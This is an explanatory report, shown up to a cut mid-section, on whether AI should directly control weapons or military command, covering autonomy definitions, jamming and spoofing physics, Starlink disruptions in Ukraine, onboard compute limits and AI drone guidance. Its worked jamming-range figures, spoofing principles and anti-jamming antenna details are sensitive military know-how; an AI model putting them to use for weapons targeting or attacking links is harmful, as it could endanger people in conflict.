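# AI in Direct Control of Weapons and Military Command: The Dangers and the Plausible Uses

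## Weapons, command and the kinds of AI involved

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of the work of finding targets, guiding weapons or planning operations. Older forms are used in homing missiles and, since 1980, in warship guns that aim and fire themselves at incoming missiles. Newer forms learn from large collections of data, at first to recognise objects in camera images and more recently to read orders, write plans and assign tasks in ordinary language.

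This report distinguishes weapon control from command because people who argue about "killer robots" often have only one of them in mind. Weapon control is steering, aiming or firing one or more weapons. Command is deciding what forces should do, with which means and within what limits, and ordering them to do it. An AI system has direct control of either when its output takes effect on weapons or forces without a person approving each action.

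Two questions need separate answers. The first is whether it would be dangerous to give advanced AI direct control of weapons or military command, especially the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The second is which military uses of AI are plausible, meaning that the equipment works in wartime conditions and people can keep its errors within bounds. Direct control by AI could be sensible on a missile even if it would be reckless in a headquarters.

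Campaigners have warned about autonomous weapons for years. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that these weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, miss subtle clues to people's intentions, and make it hard to hold anyone accountable. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which summarises that paper, adds that militaries may want such weapons because they could operate where an enemy has cut the radio link. Most of this debate concerns weapon control. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both formerly of the US Defense Department, maintain that the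 disputes over autonomous weapons and over the safety of the most advanced AI models are about different problems.

### The steps of an attack

US doctrine divides an attack on a target that turns up at short notice, such as a howitzer shelling a road, into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain", according to *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a guide from the military handbook publisher The Lightning Press.

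1. Find. Drones, satellites and radars search the area. Software can scan the video and flag anything shaped like a vehicle, which spares people hours of watching empty fields.
2. Fix, or identify. Somebody has to establish what the object is and exactly where it stands. A recognition program can attach the label "howitzer" and a confidence score. Whether the thing is a wreck, a decoy or a gun that friendly troops captured last week is a harder matter. Italy, in a reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016), placed positive identification of short-notice targets in this step.
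3. Track. The howitzer drives off. Software matches each new sighting to the last one, so that the gun that comes out from behind the trees is still the gun that went in.
4. Target, or decide. Officers choose a weapon, estimate the harm to anyone nearby, check the law and their rules of engagement, and approve the attack or drop it. Software can pair weapons with targets, calculate blast areas and draft a recommendation.
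5. Engage, or strike. A crew launches the weapon. Terminal guidance, meaning steering over the last stretch of flight to a target already chosen, can run entirely on board.
6. Assess. Somebody looks at what the strike did. Software can compare images from before and after, and a mistake here means either a second attack on scrap metal or a live howitzer that the brigade has crossed off its list.

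When software does one of these jobs and people do the rest, a person has a chance to catch its mistakes at the next step. Linking the steps without a person in between removes that chance. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, an autonomous weapon goes directly from identification to engagement, so a false identification can kill at once. Decision-support software, which proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to accept or reject, is involved in many more phases of targeting but leaves the final decision to a person. SIPRI also warns that the line between the two can blur in practice, depending on how a force uses each system.

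### From one weapon to nuclear forces

The six steps describe a single strike. A unit with forty drones and a dozen possible targets must also decide which drone goes where, in what order, and what the others do when one fails. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this layer orchestration and separates it from autonomy on the individual platform. Its main example is Delta, the Ukrainian software that merges reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians into one picture and tracks whose drone is where.

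In a campaign, commanders also have to decide what the attacks are for, which kinds of target matter most, how much risk to civilians the aim justifies and when to stop, and sensor data cannot settle these questions. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish three stages: the decision to start an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of a particular weapon against a particular target. A guidance program affects only the third stage, while a general model that drafts plans for a headquarters can influence all three.

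Mistakes are also harder to notice at higher levels of command. A missile hits or misses within minutes, whereas a badly chosen campaign objective may look reasonable for weeks. Nuclear command means judging whether a warning of attack is genuine, deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, and passing the order to the crews. No two nuclear powers have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so there are no past cases on which to train or test a model for that decision. A wrong launch order also cannot be corrected afterwards.

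### Automatic defences

The simplest of these systems have controlled weapons fire for decades. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) traces automatic air defence to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory built during the Second World War, and finds that the operating principle has not changed since. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with such defences. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, Horowitz put the number of militaries with autonomous weapons at "basically 40". The two figures probably cover different things, since SIPRI's map also includes semi-automatic systems.

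The best-known example is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends a ship against missiles and aircraft that have got past its other defences. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it entered service aboard the carrier Coral Sea in 1980 and performs the whole chain of search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment itself. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a 1,550-round magazine, so a full magazine lasts about 21 seconds.

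Very little of this resembles modern AI. According to SIPRI, the control system checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. Phalanx engages an object only if it is on a collision course and its speed is within preset limits, which the crew can adjust. These rules don't require the system to recognise what the object is.

Militaries let machines decide when to fire because machines react faster than people. Britain's Rapier missile system needs six seconds from detection to launch. The active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at tanks have far less time. One that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away. SIPRI concludes that nobody could authorise or even supervise an individual shot in that time. The tank's crew can switch the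 system off but cannot veto a particular interception.

Most governments tolerated such weapons because the weapons had so little to deal with. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for new treaty rules, describes them as mostly defensive, often fixed in place, close to their operators and limited to set target profiles. Horowitz describes an operator who switches Phalanx over to its algorithm when too many missiles are coming in. A person has already decided that the ship is under attack, and the machine only has to deal with fast objects flying towards the ship.

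### What counts as autonomous

Most writers start from the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. These definitions depend on who selects the target.

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still track and identify objects, rank the selected targets, time the shot and home in.
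- An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators intervene and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The Congressional Research Service matches these classes to more common terms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, which roughly fits the semi-autonomous class. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the attack. With a human out of the loop, a person does neither. The match is imperfect because, under the directive, supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, not a separate class.

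The classification depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. The same drone, with a camera and a program that recognises tanks, can fall into any of three categories depending on how it is used. If the pilot marks one tank on the screen and the drone flies into it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the drone is sent to a valley with orders to hit any tank of a given model, the weapon is autonomous. If someone can also watch and abort that attack over a video link, the weapon is operator-supervised.

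Older weapons are already close to these boundaries. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, describes two-stage munitions that release smaller ones over a group of vehicles chosen by a person, after which each small munition selects its own vehicle to hit. Horowitz describes a missile that homes in on radar signals. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches the missile, which switches on its seeker some distance later without supervision. It counts as semi-autonomous because tactics are supposed to ensure that the seeker finds only the radar the pilot meant. The missile cannot detect whether that radar is on a hospital roof.

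The directive requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service reads that as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why a force uses a weapon, which is a looser requirement than manual control. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although a Defense Department official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026 that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz (2025), who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, had already listed this belief among the myths about US policy in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised defences such as Phalanx are exempt if they engage objects, not people.

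Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the law and policy forum Just Security in July, argues that "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning even among those who build and buy such weapons. Officials and companies conflate different terms. Armed forces class some weapons that can technically select and attack targets alone as semi-autonomous, because doctrine tells operators to use them that way. Contractors choose whichever label wins the contract. Tan wants the existing definitions updated, not replaced. The reliance on doctrine seems the most serious of these problems, since a commander under pressure can change doctrine much faster than an engineer can change a weapon.

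Bondar and Mande would also count any software agent that can select and engage targets without an operator as an autonomous weapon, because they think the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that directs it. The directive, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise in June 2026, excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Horowitz and Kahn defend this exclusion for decision-support programs because the programs recommend targets and people then decide whether to pass them on. They are right that such a program is not a weapon as long as an officer really does choose. But Bondar and Mande are right about cases where the officer's approval has become automatic or disappeared, and the present definitions are hard to apply to the program that made the choice. A language model cannot count as the "operator" in these cases either. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed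 out that the 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person.

Diplomats have had the same difficulty. On 4 September 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any set of weapons and technical parts "operating together" that is "capable" of recognising a target, choosing it and attacking it with deadly effect without a human operator stepping in. Aurel Sari shows in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) how broad this could be. In a network where any sensor may feed any weapon, it may not be possible to determine in advance which components belong to the system. The description also depends on what a weapon is capable of doing, while the US semi-autonomous class depends on what it is *intended* to do. A drone that is semi-autonomous by doctrine alone might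 therefore well be autonomous under the UN description.

### Narrow models and general models

These definitions don't depend on the kind of AI used, but the kind makes a large practical difference. A narrow model is software trained for one task, such as recognising and following a vehicle in a camera image. For this task, the model returns boxes around objects in the image, each with a label from a short list and a score between 0 and 1. The guidance program acts on scores above some threshold. Common object detectors have from a few million to several tens of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and fit on a small computer inside a drone.

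A general model, usually a language model, performs many tasks from written instructions. It can take in an order, a map, a manual or a stream of reports, and it produces text, such as a plan, a target list or a command to another program. One variety, the vision-language-action model, takes video of a robot's surroundings and a text instruction and produces instructions for the robot to carry out, according to *Swarm control*, an article in the trade magazine Uncrewed Systems.

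The US company Scout AI combines both levels in its Fury system. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that a model with more than 100 billion parameters plans the mission and delegates to models with about 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones, which then command the driving and flight software. At one byte per parameter, the large model takes up more than 100 gigabytes, compared with perhaps 20 megabytes for a detector.

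A model's size affects where it can run. OpenAI has said that its military agreement keeps its models in data centres and off "edge devices", meaning computers on the weapons themselves. The reasoning, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, is that a weapon making its own decisions in real time has to carry its model with it. This restriction keeps the models from controlling a weapon in its last seconds of flight, but a model in a data centre could still choose the target an hour earlier.

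The two kinds differ even more in how they can be tested. For a detector, engineers can collect labelled images and count how often it misses a tank and how often it reports one that isn't there. They can then work out the consequences of even a low error rate. At 30 frames a second, one false alarm per 10,000 frames comes to about eleven an hour. Snow, camouflage and decoys can make those rates unreliable, but testers know roughly which conditions to vary.

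There is no comparable set of correct answers for testing a model that plans an operation. Two competent officers may write different plans, and the quality of either depends on facts that come out later. The number of possible situations also grows quickly, since twenty yes-or-no circumstances (is the bridge open, is the ceasefire holding, are there refugees on the road) make more than a million combinations. Horowitz and Kahn therefore expect weapons to carry narrow, well-bounded software. They see no clear value yet in putting language models on weapons, and they think it would require much more testing. The directive calls for further tests whenever a system acquires a new operating state, a rule that is hard to interpret for a model whose behaviour can change with the wording of an order.

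The table lists real systems by function, with long-established rule-based automation in its own column. Cells are blank where there is no well-known public example. One entry is a Swedish drone whose software chose a target using a map that a person had drawn, as Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

| Function | Fixed rules | Narrow model | General model |
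|---|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | S-400 air defence, which tracks over 300 targets (SIPRI) | AI analysis of live video in Delta (CSIS) | |
| Rank threats | Iron Dome, which predicts where a rocket will land (SIPRI) | | |
| Steer to a chosen target | AIM-9 heat-seeking missile (CNAS) | Bumblebee drone in Ukraine (Transformer) | Fury's smaller models on drones (Jacobs) |
| Select a target and fire | Phalanx (US Navy) | Swedish drone with a human-drawn map (Amir) | |
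| Plan a mission and assign tasks | | | Fury Orchestrator (Scout AI) |

Fury is hard to classify under these definitions. Scout AI (2026) states that the system submits its plan to the commander for approval before executing it, while Jacobs reports that the strike sequence ran without real-time human intervention, and both can be true. Under the directive, the weapon would be semi-autonomous if the commander approved a plan to destroy one particular truck, but autonomous if the plan was to destroy whatever trucks the drones found, even though the same models would give the same kinds of orders in both cases.

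## Radio links and jamming: what physics allows

Fury's largest model runs on a separate machine from the drones it directs, so it has to send its orders by radio, as does a pilot with a headset and a controller. An enemy who breaks the link stops the model or the pilot from controlling the drone, and much of the military case for putting AI on the weapon itself is based on this vulnerability.

### What the link carries

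A typical remotely piloted attack drone receives steering commands and sends back video. Many larger drones and guided bombs also calculate their position from timing signals sent by navigation satellites. *Learning Self-Awareness Models for Physical Layer Security in Cognitive and AI-enabled Radios* (2022) models a control link in which the drone receives pitch, yaw and roll commands every 50 milliseconds, or once per metre of flight at 20 metres a second. The video needs hundreds of times more data than the commands, which need very little.

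Jamming means overwhelming one of these signals with stronger noise. The textbook *EW 102* points out that it works only at a receiver. The command receiver is on the drone, which gets closer to the enemy's jammer as it flies toward the target, while the video receiver is back with the operator. A jammer beside the target therefore mainly disrupts the commands.

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver takes for real ones. A spoofer can imitate the operator's commands to steer a drone away, or imitate navigation satellite signals to make the drone miscalculate its position. Encryption makes commands much harder to fake.

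An enemy can intercept a radio link without disrupting it. *Electronic Warfare*, a set of U.S. Air Force Academy course slides, lists locating the transmitter as one purpose of interception. Encryption can hide what an operator sends, but it cannot hide that someone is transmitting from a particular location. A headquarters that exchanges large amounts of data with a distant model has the same problem.

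### How far the drone gets

Radio power spreads out as it travels, so at twice the distance a receiver collects a quarter as much. Engineers compare the jammer's signal with the operator's, as both arrive at the drone, by the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S. In free space and with equal antennas,

J/S = (jammer power / operator power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

where both distances run to the drone.

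Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second towards a target 10 km from its operator, and a jammer ten times as powerful as the operator's transmitter stands next to the target. Halfway there, the drone is equally far from the operator and the jammer, so J/S is 10. A link that tolerates a J/S of no more than 10 fails at this point, with 5 km and 250 seconds of flight left. A link that tolerates a J/S of 100 lasts until the drone is about 3.16 times as far from the operator as from the jammer, which happens about 2.4 km from the target, or 120 seconds before impact.

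It is much harder to keep the link until the drone is 500 metres from the jammer, roughly the range at which one Ukrainian guidance system locked on to its target in a trial. The operator is then 19 times as far away as the jammer, and J/S is 10 × 19², or 3,610. That is about 35.6 decibels (dB), where every 10 dB means a factor of ten. A more powerful transmitter is of limited help, because the jammer's advantage grows without limit as the drone approaches it.

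The table gives the same calculation for free space and for signals close to the ground, where power falls faster, with the fourth power of distance. The ground column assumes the operator's and the jammer's antennas are equally high.

| J/S the link tolerates | Link fails, free space | Link fails, near the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0 dB) | 7.6 km out, 380 s left | 6.4 km out, 320 s left |
| 10 (10 dB) | 5 km out, 250 s left | 5 km out, 250 s left |
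| 100 (20 dB) | 2.4 km out, 120 s left | 3.6 km out, 180 s left |
| 3,610 (35.6 dB) | 0.5 km out, 25 s left | 1.9 km out, 93 s left |

The fourth-power rule comes from *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article in the electronic warfare trade journal JED. In its example, two ground radios are 3 km apart and a jammer is 4 km from one of them. At that radio, the jamming is about 3 dB stronger than the message. The two signals become equally strong if the other radio moves to within roughly 2.5 km. If the jammer moves 1 km closer, the radios have to be within 1.9 km of each other. Foot soldiers can sometimes walk towards each other, but a drone operator can't close the distance this way when the target is beside the jammer.

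The distances in the table are best read as the middle of a wide range, because real landscapes are less regular than either column implies. A hill between the jammer and the drone protects the link, but the link can also fail without jamming if a hill blocks the operator's signal. Such blockage is common in an attack, because the drone loses its line of sight to the operator as it descends to its target. *Communication Channel Modelling of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2026) finds that signal loss on such links depends strongly on whether there is a clear line of sight, and that reflections from buildings and the ground add to the direct signal. *A Robust UAV-Based Approach for Power-Modulated Jammer Localization Using DoA* (2024) accounts for terrain, obstacles and weather by adding a random term to the distance law.

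Antennas matter more than transmitters. In this example, an operator's antenna that concentrates ten times as much power in the drone's direction cancels the jammer's advantage. JED's article attributes most improvements in both communications and jamming to antenna performance. A directional antenna on the drone would also help by picking up less jamming from ahead, but it has to keep pointing back towards the operator while the drone manoeuvres.

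### False positions and better antennas

Satellite navigation is much easier to jam than a control link because the satellites are so far away. A GPS satellite is about 20,200 km up and radiates the equivalent of some 500 watts towards the Earth. A one-watt jammer 10 km from a receiver has a five-hundredth of that power but is about 2,000 times closer, so the same formula gives a J/S of roughly 8,000.

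Spoofing takes more skill than jamming. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of several satellite signals, and a timing error of one microsecond corresponds to a distance error of about 300 metres. If the false signals are slightly stronger than the real ones and their timing drifts slowly, the receiver may follow them without detecting a fault. The founder of the company behind Lima, a Ukrainian system that protects cities from satellite-guided bombs, described it as a mixture of jamming, spoofing and a cyberattack on the navigation receiver (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine learned how to jam Russian bombs*, 2025).

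Russia responded to jamming with controlled-reception-pattern antennas, which combine signals from several elements to cancel whatever arrives from a jammer's direction. More elements allow an antenna to cancel more directions. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russia's Kometa antennas went from four elements to eight by March 2024, 12 by April 2025 and now 16. Some bombs carry two of the 16-element units. According to UNIAN's *РЕБ не справляється* ("Electronic warfare is not coping", 2026), Ukraine would need to jam a 32-element receiver from at least 32 directions at once to suppress it.

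Both outlets report a study that the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua published in December 2026. Its journalists counted bomb craters in satellite images of two heavily bombed parts of the front. Near Selydove in June 2025, 285 of the 704 craters they found lay outside open fields. Random bombing would have put about 218 there, so the bombs hit tree lines and other likely shelters 1.3 times as often as random bombing would have. On the Huliaipole front between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from almost 2 to 3.5.

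That is decent evidence that accuracy improved, but weaker evidence for why. The researchers did not know where each bomb was supposed to land, and they compared different places as well as different years. Russian aircrews may also have chosen more targets in tree lines. Accuracy fell slightly from May to July, which the researchers tentatively attribute to Ukrainian adaptation. That fits the view that electronic warfare still has some effect. Clement Molin, an independent analyst quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate*, found that about half of all these bombs land in open terrain, with precision between 10% and 90% depending on the sector. The two findings are compatible, since 60% of the craters in the 2025 sample were in fields, and accuracy could improve a great deal from that level while many bombs still missed. The exact size of the gain is uncertain,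 but the researchers attribute it to improved radio equipment, an explanation that does not require a program that recognises targets.

### When somebody else owns the link

A satellite internet terminal mounted on top of a drone points upwards, away from jammers on the ground, and works far beyond the range of an ordinary radio. Ukraine came to rely on SpaceX's Starlink and its military version, Starshield, for this connection. But a software fault or a decision in another country can cut it along the whole front.

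In July 2025, Starlink failed globally for about two and a half hours, and a Ukrainian drone commander said his forces had to postpone several combat operations, according to Mediafax's *Pana globală Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ale Ucrainei*, which draws on Reuters. In February 2026, SpaceX cut off Russian forces' access to Starlink, after they had been mounting terminals on attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), a Washington research group, judged that the cutoff was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges.

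On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian forces' Starshield terminals began to lose their connection above about 161 km/h. A presidential adviser quoted in *Ukraine accuses SpaceX of crippling drone missions as ties with US worsen* (2026) said that nobody had warned the armed forces. One Ukrainian corps reported interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h, long enough for a drone to travel 300 to 670 metres. The terminals worked at full speed again on 24 October, but on 12 November President Zelensky said that the limit was back. By the end of November it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to two military sources cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

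How much the speed limit hurt Ukrainian forces depended on whether they needed a satellite link at speed. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) reports heavy losses and cancelled missions among strike drones with ranges of 50 to 200 km, many of which fly at about twice the limit. Ground units with stationary terminals and pilots of short-range drones with radio links of about 15 km barely noticed the change. The effect on air defence is less clear. Zelensky said that slower interceptors had let some Russian strikes through, but the Institute for the Study of War calculated that the interception rate for jet-powered drones fell only from 77% to about 74% during the October restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026). A change of three points over ten days could easily be chance, and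 Ukraine could also fall back on F-16s and gun turrets for air defence, while it had fewer substitutes for strike missions over occupied territory.

Responsibility for the limit is still disputed. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US government controls Starshield, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the decisions were Musk's. SpaceX told Ukraine's defence ministry that it had imposed no restrictions. Whoever is responsible, a force whose drones take orders from a model in a distant data centre would depend on the satellite company, the model's owner and any government with power over either.

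### Cable, frequency changes and relays

Onboard AI is one of several answers to jamming, and the most successful alternative so far is fibre-optic cable. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it that carries commands and video as light, so there is no radio signal to jam or locate. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth. In November, NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported that Russia had put the cable on its Molniya drones, which fly at a height of about 50 metres. The same month, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) described 100 km reels on sale in Russia.

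The success of fibre-guided drones has made the fibre expensive. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times, puts the price of good fibre at nearly $30 a kilometre, up from about $4. The cable for a 30 km flight can cost close to $1,000. Analysts at the Chinese bank Huatai Securities estimated that drone makers might need 146 million km of fibre in 2026. That estimate may be too high, because it amounts to more than 22 km for each of the 6.5 million small attack drones that Ukraine and Russia plan to build, including those that fly by radio. Some Ukrainian manufacturers have gone back to wireless control or to Starlink terminals, which cost about $300 but make the drones dependent on Starlink. Cables can also snag or break, and the reel adds weight that could otherwise be used for explosives.

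As long as the fibre-optic cable to the weapon holds, the operator can see the target until impact and can break off the attack. A computer at the launch site could use the cable just as well, so a large model could in principle steer the weapon without being on board.

Changing frequency is easier. A jammer has a fixed amount of power and must either concentrate it on one channel, which the operator can leave, or spread it over many. Covering ten times the bandwidth leaves about a tenth of the power in the channel the link is using, according to the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack*. If the jammer in the example had to cover a hundred channels evenly, a link that tolerates a J/S of 10 would last until about 900 metres from the target instead of failing at 5 km. The Academy's slides give the example of SINCGARS, a US military radio that changes frequency 111 times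 a second.

The jammer's crew can adapt as well. Some jammers listen for a signal and transmit only when and where they find one. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of drone communications, describes a device by Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec that used knowledge of the radio protocol to disrupt two widely used remote-control systems. It needed less power than a jammer that sweeps across the band. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes drone operators and jamming crews reacting to each other, with the operators using brief gaps in the jamming.

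Relays shorten the distance the operator's signal has to travel. If a drone with a transmitter like the operator's hovers on the direct line, 2 km short of the target, a link that tolerates a J/S of 10 now fails 1 km from the target instead of 5 km. But the relay must still receive the operator's commands. It is 8 km from the operator and 2 km from the jammer, so its J/S is 160 and its own link would already have failed. Engineers can get round this with a directional antenna, another frequency band or a chain of more relays. All of these add cost, and each extra relay is another thing to shoot down. Both armies are trying versions of this. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces use mesh networks, in which drones pass messages along, and have upgraded the "mothership" drones that carry smaller ones forward. Links between drones create further problems once the drones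 have to divide up work.

In April 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence tested small attack drones from eight Ukrainian manufacturers under several types of jamming. The drones flew up to 25 km and some hit their targets, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe. The minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that proven designs would go straight into supply. The announcement gives no success rate, jamming strength or breakdown of the methods, so it is unclear how much of the result came from AI and how much from better radios. Still, the test suggests that wireless drones can fly up to 25 km under at least some realistic jamming.

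### Software on board

Once the link fails, only something on board the weapon can control it. According to the drone-communications survey, an autonomous drone that loses its control and video links continues its mission, while the loss is far more serious for a drone flown by an operator. In the 10 km example, onboard software would have to control the weapon for the last 250, 120 or 25 seconds, depending on the radio.

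A narrow model can do this on modest hardware. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a computer module smaller than a bank card, has 8 gigabytes of memory and draws 7 to 25 watts. An object detector uses less than 1% of that memory. The Ukrainian company F-Drones is developing an interceptor with AI guidance for about $7,000, compared with $20,000 to $70,000 for other interceptor drones, according to TSN's *Украина сбивала меньше реактивных дронов из-за ограничений Starshield* (2026).

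Language models are much harder to run on a drone. Nvidia's far more powerful Jetson Thor, on sale since August 2025, draws 40 to 130 watts and has 128 gigabytes of memory, in principle enough for a model of 100 billion parameters at one byte each. But an ordinary language model must read all its parameters from memory for each fragment of a word it produces, and Thor reads about 273 gigabytes a second. This limits it to about 27 fragments a second for a model of 10 billion parameters and fewer than three for one of 100 billion. An order of 50 fragments would take the smaller model almost 2 seconds, in which the drone flies 37 metres, and the larger one 18 seconds, in which it flies more than 360. Models that use only some of their parameters at a time are faster, as are models that output motor commands instead of words.

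Power and price matter too. A small quadcopter needs a few hundred watts to stay in the air, so a computer that draws another 130 shortens the flight. Nvidia launched Thor's developer kit at $3,499, half the price of the whole F-Drones interceptor. Thor makes more sense on a ground vehicle or a large aircraft that comes back, while a small detector is the obvious choice for a weapon that destroys itself.

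### The recall problem

Software that no longer needs a link may also be impossible to stop. A minute after the drone in the example loses contact, a bus might pull up beside the target, or the soldiers there might surrender. A pilot with a working link could call off the attack, but without one it will stop only if the software recognises the change, and few programs that follow a vehicle are designed to recognise surrender.

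The longer a drone can fly after losing contact, the larger the area where it might come down. At 20 metres a second, a drone that loses contact with 250 seconds of flight left could in principle come down anywhere within 5 km, an area of about 79 square kilometres. With 25 seconds left, the area is less than one square kilometre. This is a good reason to improve the radio link even when the weapon has excellent guidance, since every extra kilometre of working link shortens the uncontrolled part of the flight.

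US policy deals with the problem by setting limits in advance. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Jamming may block that input, in which case the weapon must end the engagement. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions off, which may also need a radio link. Human Rights Watch notes that the directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes of failure.

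The earlier, 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications from selecting and attacking targets that an operator had not already chosen. The weapon could still finish the attack on the tank that the pilot had marked. By that standard, losing the link is a tolerable reason to let software steer the weapon, but a poor reason to let it choose another target.

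The enemy can still jam a drone that gives up whenever it loses contact, but nobody can call back a drone that carries on without a link. A time limit on carrying on is the most dependable compromise, because a clock needs no outside signal. A boundary on the map is less dependable, because a drone receiving spoofed position signals may be on the wrong side of it without any sign of error.

### Does jamming rule out AI command?

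In a real war, an enemy could largely prevent a general model in a distant data centre from steering individual weapons by cutting its links to them, though this doesn't mean that such a model could never command forces. Steering over the control link described above requires 20 commands a second, so a model that takes 2 seconds to answer is 40 commands late. Sending the model video from forty drones, at 4 megabits a second each, would also require 160 megabits a second. A transmission of that size has to get through the jamming and may reveal the location of the headquarters that sends it.

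Command can work over a much poorer link than steering can. An order that gives a unit a target area, a deadline and a list of things it must not attack fits into a few hundred bytes. It can wait for a gap in the jamming or go by cable or courier. An army that has its own copy of a model can also run it nearby, on a server in a bunker or a truck, where the few kilowatts it needs are not very difficult to supply. After the 2025 Starlink failure, Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded the Ukrainian drone-video platform OCHI, called dependence on cloud services for command a major risk and argued for local systems that work without the internet. Smaller models can run closer to the front, as Fury's do on its vehicles, although they may plan less well than large ones.

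Human commanders also lose contact with their units, and armies have long dealt with this by issuing orders in advance. A battalion cut off from its brigade continues its mission within the limits it was given. An AI system could command drones the same way, by launching them with narrow guidance software, a target list and a time limit, even if it received nothing from them afterward. Jamming would delay the AI system's information about the battle and leave gaps in it, which would make its plans worse, but the drones would still carry out the orders they already had.

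Jamming makes remote steering by a large model a bad idea near a capable enemy, and it favours small programs on the weapons themselves. A local model can still decide what a hundred such weapons should attack. Jamming also makes an error in that decision harder to reverse, because the more a commander settles in advance to get round it, the less anybody can change after launch.

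## Field results and trials of AI guidance in Ukraine

Many Ukrainian drones already carry small guidance programs of the kind that jamming makes more useful. Ukraine's forces began buying drones with AI features in 2024, when they ordered 10,000, about one in every 200 drones they contracted that year. The figure comes from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for medium-range ones.

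*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that AI at the front mainly steers drones in their last seconds of flight, corrects routes and follows targets, while people decide whether to kill. Some newer drones also search for targets themselves, but there is much less evidence about them.

### Following a target that someone has picked

The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives and sends video from its camera to its pilot. The pilot flies it towards the enemy, finds a target, such as a truck, and marks it on the screen. The software stores how that patch of the picture looks. In the next frame, it searches nearby for the most similar patch, moves the mark there and corrects the drone's course. It repeats this many times a second until impact. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS a system in which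 the pilot flips one switch and a red square closes around a moving truck. One algorithm then follows the truck while another flies the drone.

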